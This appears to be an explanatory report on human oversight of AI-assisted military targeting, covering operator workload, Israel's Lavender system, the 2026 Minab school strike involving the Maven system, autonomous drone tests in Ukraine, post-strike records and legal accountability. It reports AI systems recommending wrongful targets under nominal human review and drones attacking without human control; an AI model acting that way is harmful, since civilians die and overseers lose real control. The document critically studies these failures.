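A drone that can fly alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention has a fan-out of 11, meaning one operator can fly 11 of them. But if each drone proposes a target every five minutes and a proper check takes 10 minutes, the fan-out falls to 1.5, so the operator can properly supervise only one. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the higher figure, but an army using the drones for strikes would need one reviewer for each.

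Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets, with each person controlling 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they performed worse on three separate measures and were less aware of what was happening. The results suggested that people do markedly worse once they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. In the 10-minute example, that would mean planning for about four checks an hour instead of six.

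The best-known field trials with real swarms were part of OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At its final exercise, at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in November 2021, one commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed more than 100 ground and air robots through missions in a mock town. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, by Adams, Hamell and Walker, reports that the estimates frequently exceeded the overload threshold, but that the commander still completed the missions.

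This is good evidence that one person can move a hundred robots around a town, but weak evidence about strikes. The commander was on the team that built the system, so an ordinary soldier might do worse. Printed markers also stood in for the things the robots had to find, so the commander did not have to judge whether a blurred shape was a soldier or a farmer.

Ukraine is also using a software interface that lets one person manage several robots at once, according to the Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*. Ukrainian developers stress that a human keeps control of lethal targeting, but the article finds that battlefield pressure is testing that rule.

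### Lavender

The most detailed account of rushed approvals concerns strikes on people rather than vehicles. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* of Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known militants to identify their characteristics, then used to find other people who shared them. Early in the war, the officers said, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects, whom the army could then attack in their homes.

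These officers said the army approved the wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent accuracy. One officer, who called the reviewer's role "a stamp of approval", described spending about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in such roles.

A 10 percent error rate across all 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Checking for a woman's voice or name could catch some of these errors, but it would miss a male police officer or aid worker whose phone habits resembled a militant's. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. Spending 10 minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, or one week's work for about 155 people, although properly establishing whether someone belongs to an armed group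 could take far longer.

The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

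The disagreement about what to call the software matters less than it seems, because a database that scores people could fit both descriptions. The more important disagreement is over the checks, where the military described what its analysts must do and the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Accounts from six people who worked with the system are substantial evidence about practice, but the six were anonymous, and no outsider has published an audit of Lavender or of the approvals.

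If the officers are right, the reviewers lacked time and, for most names, independent information. The Lemkin Institute, an advocacy group that works against genocide, argues that a 20-second assessment cannot count as meaningful control because it leaves no time to consider foreseeable changes in the situation. A reviewer might be able to confirm that a target is a tank in 20 seconds, but would need far longer to establish what a stranger does for a living.

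### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States fired two missiles at the school, killing 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts are somewhat higher. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

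The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that a sports field had since been painted on the asphalt and the walls had been painted blue and pink. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, which ran the campaign.

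An intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg investigation that similarly found that some analysts saw the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database.

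AI's contribution is less certain. American officials have confirmed using it in the campaign, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Maven Smart System helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. The evidence about Minab comes mostly from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They told Bloomberg that Maven used the outdated entry and included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

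| Claim | Evidence by late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Published finding of the UN mission |
| US records still listed the site as military | Officials' accounts to several news organisations, which agree |
| Maven recommended the site | People involved in the Pentagon review, speaking to Bloomberg |
| Some staff trusted Maven too much | The same people |
| Staff blindly followed Maven, with no verification | An allegation that goes further than Bloomberg's sources |
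| AI misread an image of the school | Officials called an AI error unlikely in March, and the later accounts blame old records |

*AI, international law, and the Minab test* records that many news outlets and campaign groups alleged blind obedience early on. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* said that in late March the investigation was still considering human failure, an AI-assisted system or both as possible causes. The Decoder reports that Maven contained Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't show that Claude helped recommend the school.

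Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes former military leaders who thought the site had probably come from a target list that the US had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Bloomberg's account is compatible with this, because Maven could have recommended a site that people had put on the list years earlier. In that case, the software carried forward a human mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes this argument and adds that the greater speed left fewer chances to verify the intelligence.

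Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, and Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the strike. But a reviewer who checked Maven's recommendation only against the database would have found that the two matched. A current satellite image could have revealed the error.

Nothing about the target required a quick decision. The school was at a fixed site, which planners could have examined months before the war. Spending two hours checking each of 1,000 first-day targets would take 2,000 hours, or 50 people working for a week, the same as in the Avengers example. An army that wants to surprise its enemy by striking many places at once can still check the targets beforehand.

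The Pentagon had fewer people whose job was to check strikes. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the Minab site, and linked their absence to staff cuts. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining civilian-protection work.

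The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI could work well if it compares each record with recent satellite images and flags those that no longer match, but just searching the same records faster would achieve little.

The public still can't check most of this. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by 23 October.

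One bad strike also can't show whether Maven makes targeting better or worse overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths doesn't by itself show that AI caused it, since a military that strikes more often, or under looser rules, will also kill more civilians. But the Pentagon claims a benefit, and it has the records that could demonstrate it.

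### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, with Minab in the background. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. In Ukraine, AI had shortened some decisions from hours to minutes.

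Her claim is modest, and the experiments support it. It doesn't imply that human approval is worthless, or that a decision made in minutes is always worse than one made in hours. If software collects in two minutes the video that an officer once needed two hours to find, the officer may have more time to study it.

Witnesses also warned that AI can shape a decision while leaving the person who approves it formally responsible. The page for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists the Lavender investigation and a New York Times article on the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia among the documents submitted for the record. The two cases call for different remedies because reviewers could approve or refuse the names Lavender produced, but nobody could do so for the drone's final choice.

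One of the witnesses came from Human Rights Watch, which wants more than better review. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states agree on rules. This would remove the danger of overtrust, but it is hard to define which uses count as the basis for a decision. An officer who looks at a field because software flagged it, then identifies a rocket launcher on live video, has used AI to find the target but perhaps not as the basis for attacking it.

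### Approving limits in advance

Some defenders of autonomous weapons think a commander should exercise control by approving an area, a period and a type of target before launch, rather than by approving each strike. People already do this with the radar-hunting Harpy. Warship crews do something similar when they switch a close-in gun to automatic mode, since an incoming missile may leave them only seconds to respond.

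Jamming strengthens the argument for limits, because an army that keeps losing its links to its drones will be tempted to drop any rule that requires approval for each strike. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Well-chosen limits would at least keep some human judgement in an attack that nobody can supervise.

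Limits on where and how long a drone searches can also prevent more mistakes than a reviewer does. A drone that wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles will make an average of one false identification when it flies past 50 of them in a town. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of these mistakes, an average of 0.2 wrongful attacks per flight remain. If the commander instead sends the drone for half an hour to a stretch of front line where surveillance shows one civilian vehicle an hour, it will pass an average of 0.5 civilian vehicles and make 0.01 wrongful attacks per flight, even with nobody approving the strikes. A reviewer with a working link could reduce that to 0.002, so the commander should use both when possible.

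Advance approval only works if the commander knows the area. If 20 evacuation buses turn onto the road after launch, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises to 0.4, and nobody can recall the drone if its communications are jammed. A shorter approval period and more recent surveillance reduce this risk. Minab is also a warning, because planners had approved a fixed place in advance using records that were years out of date.

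Advance approval is also much easier to defend for rocket launchers than for people, who may surrender or be wounded a minute after launch.

Approving areas instead of individual targets does not remove the problem of workload. Working out who lives in an area, which roads they use and when they travel takes longer than looking at a picture of a truck. If a careful assessment takes two hours, one officer can approve four areas in an eight-hour day. If headquarters asked the same officer to approve 60, the officer would have only eight minutes for each and would approve them without a careful assessment.

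## Finding out what happened after a strike

When a commander approves an area and lets a drone choose the target, the strike may go unseen. Suppose a one-way drone hits a van on a country road and kills the family inside. The software may have labelled the van a rocket launcher, or it may have chosen a real launcher and missed. False satellite signals may have led the drone to the wrong road. An officer may have entered the wrong boundary for the search area, or someone may have meant to kill the family. The wreck looks much the same in all these cases, but each requires a different response.

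The same doubt can arise with ordinary weapons. On 1 September 2026, an explosion at a wedding in Kuhestak, Iran, killed five civilians, including boys aged 4 and 16. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), cites a Washington Post report that US Navy aircraft aimed six weapons at a nearby communications complex and one missed. If that report is correct, the wedding was not the target. The Pentagon could confirm this from its own records, but it had not publicly accepted responsibility when the members wrote in October.

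### What an investigator needs

| What to find out | Evidence that would show it | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the drone sensed | Camera images, calculated position, labels and confidence scores | The explosion destroys the drone's memory |
| Which software it ran | The exact version of the recognition model and its settings | An update has replaced it |
| What limits people set | Search area, time limit, permitted targets, confidence threshold | The crew didn't save the mission file |
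| Who authorised the launch | A name, a time and the information that person had | The officer gave the order by voice |
| What the drone hit | Video, wreckage, witnesses, hospital records | The site is behind enemy lines |

For an investigator, a drone's camera images matter more than the labels its software assigned. If the software mistook a van with a ladder on its roof for a rocket launcher, a log that contains only "rocket launcher, 0.91" repeats the mistake and gives the investigator no way to detect it. With the original images and the same software version, the investigator can run the model again to see whether it makes the same mistake, then edit out the ladder to see whether the label changes. Rounding may differ slightly between computers, but a large error should reappear. Nobody can rerun a soldier's perception, so an autonomous weapon with good records could be easier to investigate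 than a person.

Cheap one-way drones rarely leave good records. An airliner's flight recorder is heavily armoured to survive a crash, but it weighs several kilograms and costs thousands of dollars, far too much for a $500 drone. An ordinary memory card sometimes survives, but it usually ends up on the enemy's side of the front. The Zaporizhzhia drone came down on Ukrainian territory, where investigators could read its software, but they could not tell from the code alone which officer had approved the launch.

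Recording a piloted drone is much easier, because the video already reaches the ground. Half an hour of video at two megabits per second takes up about 450 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. But if jamming cuts the link a kilometre from the target, the recording lacks the last 40 seconds or so. A drone on an optical fibre can send video until impact, provided the fibre doesn't break.

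### The reported test in Ukraine

The best-known claim that autonomous drones have killed people has almost no records to support it. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (New Scientist, 2026) reports a description by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, of a test about two years earlier. He said ten quadcopters with no video or data link flew to the front line and attacked whatever they found in a given area. Operators later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple" of dead soldiers.

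Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the test took place near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, and attributes the claim to Kokhanovskyy alone. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and has little reason to, since the test would conflict with its stated policy against using AI in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy runs the drone manufacturer Aero Center, according to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), so he may benefit if people think his weapons are effective. But the claim is awkward for his government, which makes it a little more believable than an ordinary sales claim.

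Some retellings made the story sound more certain. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings and put the number of dead at two, though it included the words "if true". The manufacturer was repeating his own account, which added no evidence.

Even if the test took place as Kokhanovskyy described, a couple of bodies is a poor record of what ten drones did. The other drones may have crashed, hit vehicles, struck the same soldiers or attacked something the piloted drones never found. Artillery and piloted drones were also killing people on that front, so a body seen from the air is weak evidence of which weapon caused the death. Nobody has published evidence of whether the soldiers were already wounded or trying to surrender. The software version, the exact limits and the name of the officer who approved the test are also unknown.

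Kokhanovskyy was far more confident about the weapon. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying. But without records, his engineers could not have known how many of the ten drones had found a target, or how many had attacked the wrong one. If Russia accused Ukraine of killing men who were surrendering, neither country would have evidence to prove or refute it.

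In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had helped hunt down retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that such weapons could attack without a data link. The panel did not show that any of the drones had chosen and killed a person without an operator.

### What video revealed in Kherson

Investigators established much more about Russian attacks with piloted drones around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded in *They are hunting us* (2025) that Russian forces had committed the war crime of deliberately attacking civilians and the crime against humanity of murder. The attacks began in July 2024 and had killed almost 150 civilians by May 2025.

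The commission started with more than 300 videos, most of them from Russian Telegram channels. The footage could only have come from the attacking drones. Investigators worked out exactly where 124 of the videos were filmed, and identified and interviewed some of the victims. They interviewed 91 people in all and also collected death certificates and medical reports.

One 23-year-old woman said she was cycling towards the city when she noticed a drone following her. It dropped an explosive that injured her leg, and a Telegram channel posted a video of the attack. In another case, hospital staff described how drones destroyed two parked ambulances. Their photographs and Russian footage showed the same burnt vehicles.

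There is strong evidence that the attacks were intentional. Most took place in daylight, and the footage showed that the pilots could see whom they were attacking. In some cases they waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive. The commission identified the attackers from the Telegram channels, which named drone units of Russia's 18th Combined Arms Army and "Dnepr" Group of Forces, and it confirmed that both formations were operating in the area. The drones themselves would have been poor evidence of who was responsible, because many were DJI models, which both sides fly.

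UN News (2025) reported that by October the commission had found attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river. The commission had also concluded that the attacks also amounted to forcible transfer of the population, which in May it had called only a possibility.

The commission had this video because people linked to the attackers chose to publish it. Russia did not answer any of the commission's questions. Without the video, investigators would have had the witnesses and the wreckage, but far less proof of what the pilots saw. The commission also looked into Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians, but couldn't corroborate them because Russia gave it no access or information. The lack of findings is therefore not evidence that the allegations are false.

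Video from an autonomous drone would be less informative about intent, since it wouldn't show what any person knew. Investigators would have to look at the drone's instructions. The Telegram channels repeatedly declared any vehicle in a "red zone" around Kherson a legitimate target. If a commander entered that rule into a drone's mission file, the file might be better evidence of intent than the video.

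### More strikes than investigators

Small drones also spread deaths across many more incidents. The Department of War (2026) assessed that American operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that all died in three strikes in Yemen. Around Kherson, a similar number died in attacks over more than ten months. In one 30-day period in 2024, the regional governor counted about 3,300 drone attacks, which killed seven people and injured 112.

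No commission could investigate 3,300 attacks a month. The commission in Kherson studied enough of them to prove a pattern, and that method works well for a deliberate campaign. Strikes caused by the same software error are harder to connect. If a recognition model mistakes a certain kind of van for a launcher, the resulting strikes may happen weeks apart under different commanders, and each will look like an isolated accident.

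The United States has recently lost most of the staff who would look into civilian harm after a strike. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman, 2026) reports that the country once had more than 150 civilian-harm specialists and now has about two dozen. According to Turse, the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and Central Command's team went from ten to one. Officials told Turse that the center's nine staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike.

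Senior officers had opposed the cuts to the civilian protection programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) describes a memo in which Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats restrict soldiers too much. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the programme was already behind schedule because of slow hiring and poor oversight, but that by February 2025 it had mostly completed seven of its 11 objectives. Its records database was due to start operating that October but has since been scrapped. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon may now be failing to follow a policy that federal law requires it to have.

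The programme still formally exists, and officials have proposed rebuilding it with a staff of about 70. Hegseth had not approved the plan by 31 August 2026, and the letter from Congress in October said Central Command still had one person working on civilian harm.

One officer can't clear the backlog of investigations. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in August that 18 incidents from the 2025 report were still under investigation, including three in Somalia. A source who spoke to The Intercept (2026) asked how an officer who had not finished the Yemen cases would handle hundreds more from Iran. If each case takes two weeks, one officer would need about four years to finish 100 cases, while the former team of ten would need about five months.

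The shortage makes official figures hard to interpret. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the command had one active civilian-casualty investigation after firing 13,629 munitions in the Iran war. He said that only one of a few dozen allegations matched an American strike. But according to Turse, he also said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The monitoring group Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. Many were probably Israeli strikes, as Bowman's sources suggest, so the number caused by American strikes could be well below Airwars' total but still well above one.

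Software may save time before a strike. In an Army exercise, the Pentagon's AI assistant cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 percent. It isn't clear from the published account whether the faster assessments were as accurate. After a strike, someone still has to find witnesses and persuade them to talk.

### Records that outlast the drone

The cheapest remedy is a file that the crew saves before take-off. It would list the drone's serial number and software version, the limits on its search, who approved the launch, and what intelligence that person had seen. The file adds no weight to the drone, and jamming can't affect it. In the 2024 test, such a file could have settled most of the questions about who approved the attack and under what rules, but it would not have shown what the drones hit.

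A commander who fears punishment could change the file afterwards. An inspector can detect this with a hash, a short string calculated from a file that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. If the crew sends the hash to the inspector at launch, the inspector can later check that the file is the original. An enemy who intercepted the hash could not work out the file's contents. But a hash can't show that the entries were true when the crew made them, and it is useless if the army refuses to hand over the file.

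Logs sent before impact could show what the drone sensed. A short text record of its position, the target's label and the confidence score needs about 200 bytes, which takes less than a fifth of a second to send over a weak link of 10,000 bits per second. Only a picture could reveal that the label was wrong, but a 50-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds to send, so jamming is much more likely to stop it. A five-kilobyte thumbnail is a reasonable compromise. It takes four seconds to send, during which the drone flies about 100 metres.

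Any transmission can also help an enemy detect the drone, so some armies will want it to stay silent. Drones in a swarm could pass their records to one due to fly home, though this would add radio traffic. A separate reconnaissance drone could stay to film the impact. Its footage is the best evidence of what was hit, but filming needs another crew and puts another drone at risk.

**A software register** would list every version, its test results, its known faults and the drones that carried it. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* points out that an update can change a weapon's abilities a week after an army buys it. The army therefore has to keep old versions, and keep them for years, since the Pentagon's latest report was still adding casualties from operations in 2018. A cheap drive can hold 1,000 versions of a 50-megabyte model. If investigators found a fault in one version,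 they could use the register to look up every other strike that used it, which might show that several apparently isolated accidents were connected.

Investigators could measure errors that nobody reports by examining a random sample of strikes. Suppose 200 of an army's 10,000 drone strikes hit the wrong thing. If investigators examine 300 strikes chosen at random, they will find about six errors and can estimate that the true rate is probably between 0.7 and 4.3 percent. At two days per strike, this would take three people about a year. The investigators must choose the strikes themselves, since a unit would be tempted to offer its best ones. Sampling would still miss nearly all of the 200 errors, so the army would also have to investigate reports from families and aid groups. Some sampled strikes will be behind enemy lines, where satellite pictures may be the only evidence.

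Some of these records would help an enemy. Images that the software misclassified show which decoys or paint schemes work against it, and a register of known faults would be even more useful. Armies therefore have good reason to show such records only to inspectors with security clearance, but much less reason to withhold totals, such as how many strikes investigators sampled, how many hit the wrong thing and how many left too little evidence to tell. If investigators can't establish what a third of the drones hit, the army has little basis for saying that its drones rarely hit civilians.

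## Who is responsible for a mistaken or unlawful attack

Investigators with complete records can learn how a wrongful attack happened and still find nobody to punish. Suppose a commander approves an area behind enemy lines for two hours, with rocket launchers as the only permitted targets. An operator launches 50 one-way drones that choose their own targets. Families fleeing a nearby town then drive into the area in farm trucks loaded with irrigation pipes. All 50 drones run the same recognition model, which misclassifies trucks carrying long pipes as rocket launchers. Six drones attack the convoy and kill 14 people. Investigators recover every image and log, and find that nobody intended to attack civilians or knew about the model's flaw.

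The victims' relatives may want someone punished, an explanation of why the attack happened, or money to live on, and different people may be responsible for each.

### The operator and the commander

A war crime is a serious violation of IHL for which a court can punish an individual. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The operator and the commander both expected the drones to hit rocket launchers, so neither meets this test.

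Some lawyers think recklessness is enough for a war crime. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I describes a reckless person as someone who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. Someone who is careless without thinking of the risk isn't reckless in this sense. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) traces the use of this standard for attacks on civilians to the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court has been stricter. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites a decision in which the court's judges required direct intent.

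Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) warns against treating recklessness as intent. The proportionality rule sometimes lets commanders attack a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. If accepting civilian deaths counted as intending them, those commanders would all be guilty of attacking civilians. This is a strong objection to a broad definition of recklessness, but a weaker one if the definition covers only unjustified risks, since a lawful attack is presumably justified.

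Under either definition, a court would probably acquit the convoy's commander, who didn't know about the flaw. The case would be different if a test report had warned that pipes fooled the model and scouts had reported families leaving by that road. Crootof gives a clearer example of recklessness, in which someone sends into a city a weapon that can't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

The operator might also be guilty of failing to stop the attack. Bo expects more such cases because people who work with autonomous weapons mostly supervise them. An operator who watched the first drone hit a family, had a working recall button and did nothing would face a serious risk of conviction. If all six drones struck within 30 seconds, or jamming had cut the link, the operator had no real chance to prevent the deaths.

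The 14 deaths would be evidence in any trial, but *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* argues that the results of an attack should rarely settle whether it was lawful.

Armies can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. *Mistakes in War* (2024), by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, describes a 2015 attack in which an American aircraft killed 42 staff and patients at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military disciplined 16 service members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. If the convoy's commander had skipped a required check of the roads, the army could reprimand the commander or remove them from command without proving intent.

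### Command responsibility

Under the criminal-law rule called command responsibility, a court can convict a superior over subordinates' crimes if the superior had effective control of the subordinates, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This is much narrower than the everyday sense in which commanders are responsible for whatever happens under their command.

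Command responsibility does not apply in the convoy case because no subordinate committed a crime. The operator made an honest mistake, and a drone can't form criminal intent. It is also doubtful that the commander had effective control, since the commander could not recall drones that had lost their links and nobody can punish a drone.

The commander had no reason to know about the flaw either. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a commander to have information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". The Rome Statute is stricter for military commanders because it also covers what they should have known, but it still requires an underlying crime.

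Courts once came closer to holding commanders responsible for everything their troops did. In 1946 the US Supreme Court let stand the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' atrocities, though no direct evidence linked him to them. Later tribunals rejected strict liability for commanders.

Once news of the convoy arrives, operators who know about the flaw and launch the same drones over the same road the next day may be acting recklessly. A commander who lets them do it could then be responsible for their crime, at least in a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt. This also gives armies an incentive not to find out what earlier drones hit, because a commander who never learns this has less reason to know about the next mistake.

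### The developer and the procurement official

A developer who deliberately programmed drones to attack civilians could face prosecution. The developers in the convoy case failed to find a flaw, so they are more likely to be sued for damages. In the United States, a manufacturer can often be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

Weapons makers have special protection from lawsuits in the US. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot blamed his death on the design of an escape hatch. The Supreme Court ruled that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A separate rule bars claims against the government over combat activities in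 wartime, and courts have used it to protect contractors too.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor* in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* describes how a former soldier, Winston Tyler Hencely, sued the contractor Fluor over a 2016 suicide bombing by a Fluor employee at an American base in Afghanistan. The Court held that the combat exception can protect a contractor only for conduct that amounts to the military's own decision. Fluor had allegedly gone against the military's instructions. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al*, a law firm's summary, explains that the *Boyle* protection likewise applies only if the government directed the conduct the lawsuit is about.

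Suppose the drones in the convoy example were American. If the Pentagon approved the recognition model's specifications, the model met them and the developer disclosed every weakness it knew about, the developer would probably be protected from liability. If the contract required tests on farm vehicles and the developer secretly skipped them, *Hencely* would help the families. They would still have to persuade an American court to hear a case about deaths in a foreign war, and to treat the skipped tests as separate from the military's decision to attack. *Hencely* doesn't settle either point, because it involved an American soldier suing over a company's supervision of its employee.

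Crootof says in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defective military products because contractors are protected from liability. *Hencely* leaves room for exceptions, but the convoy families would probably still bear the consequences themselves.

The procurement official who bought the drones may have had the best chance of preventing the attack, by requiring tests with farm trucks or refusing a model the developer had tested only on military vehicles. Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful, and Bo cites an argument that reviewers who seriously neglect this duty could be criminally responsible. A prosecutor would still have to prove the necessary intent or knowledge and show that the official's approval contributed to the deaths. That would be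 very difficult unless the official had hidden bad test results.

Nobody has tested most of these arguments in court. As of 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system.

### The state

States in the CCW have affirmed that they can't transfer accountability to machines, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) records. The law of state responsibility largely supports this. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that the conduct of a state's own armed forces counts as the state's conduct, so an attack by those forces counts as the state's whether a person or a machine carried it out. The state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

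But the state is responsible only if the attack violated international law. If the army did everything feasible to verify its targets and the flaw was undetectable, its lawyers could argue that the convoy attack was a tragic but lawful mistake. Their case would be weaker if testing with a few hundred pictures of farm trucks would have exposed the flaw. The state would then probably have breached its duty to take precautions and would owe reparation, which can include money and an apology.

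*AI, international law, and the Minab test* applies similar reasoning to the strike on the school in Minab. It concludes that the United States violated its duty of precaution and incurred state responsibility, but that neither this violation nor a targeting mistake is a war crime. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The outcome of such a case could depend on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

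Even a strong claim against a state may never reach a court. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger jet, killing 290 people, after the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled it as a fighter. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, but the United States disputed the court's authority to hear the case. In 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault. The convoy victims' families would also depend on their government to bring a claim, and on the other state to accept a court's authority or settle.

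### The responsibility-gap argument

When the law has difficulty finding anyone guilty, someone who deserves blame may be escaping it. Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap make the stronger claim that sometimes nobody deserves blame.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument in 2004 about learning machines in general:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
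2. Someone normally has this control over an ordinary machine. The manual explains what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects.
3. A learning machine can change its behaviour during use, and if it uses a neural network, nobody can read off what it has learned.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict everything it will do.
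5. Neither has enough control over those unpredictable actions, so it is unfair to hold either responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, then runs into a child. Its maker didn't program it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

The third step only partly fits the convoy case. The drones' model stopped learning before launch, and all 50 carried the same copy. Engineers could not have found the flaw by inspecting the model's parameters, but they could have tested it on as many farm trucks as they liked. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers, even if it isn't responsible for everything the machine does. This covers much of what people would blame the developer for here.

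Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Soldiers owe this much respect to those they kill, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.
2. The candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
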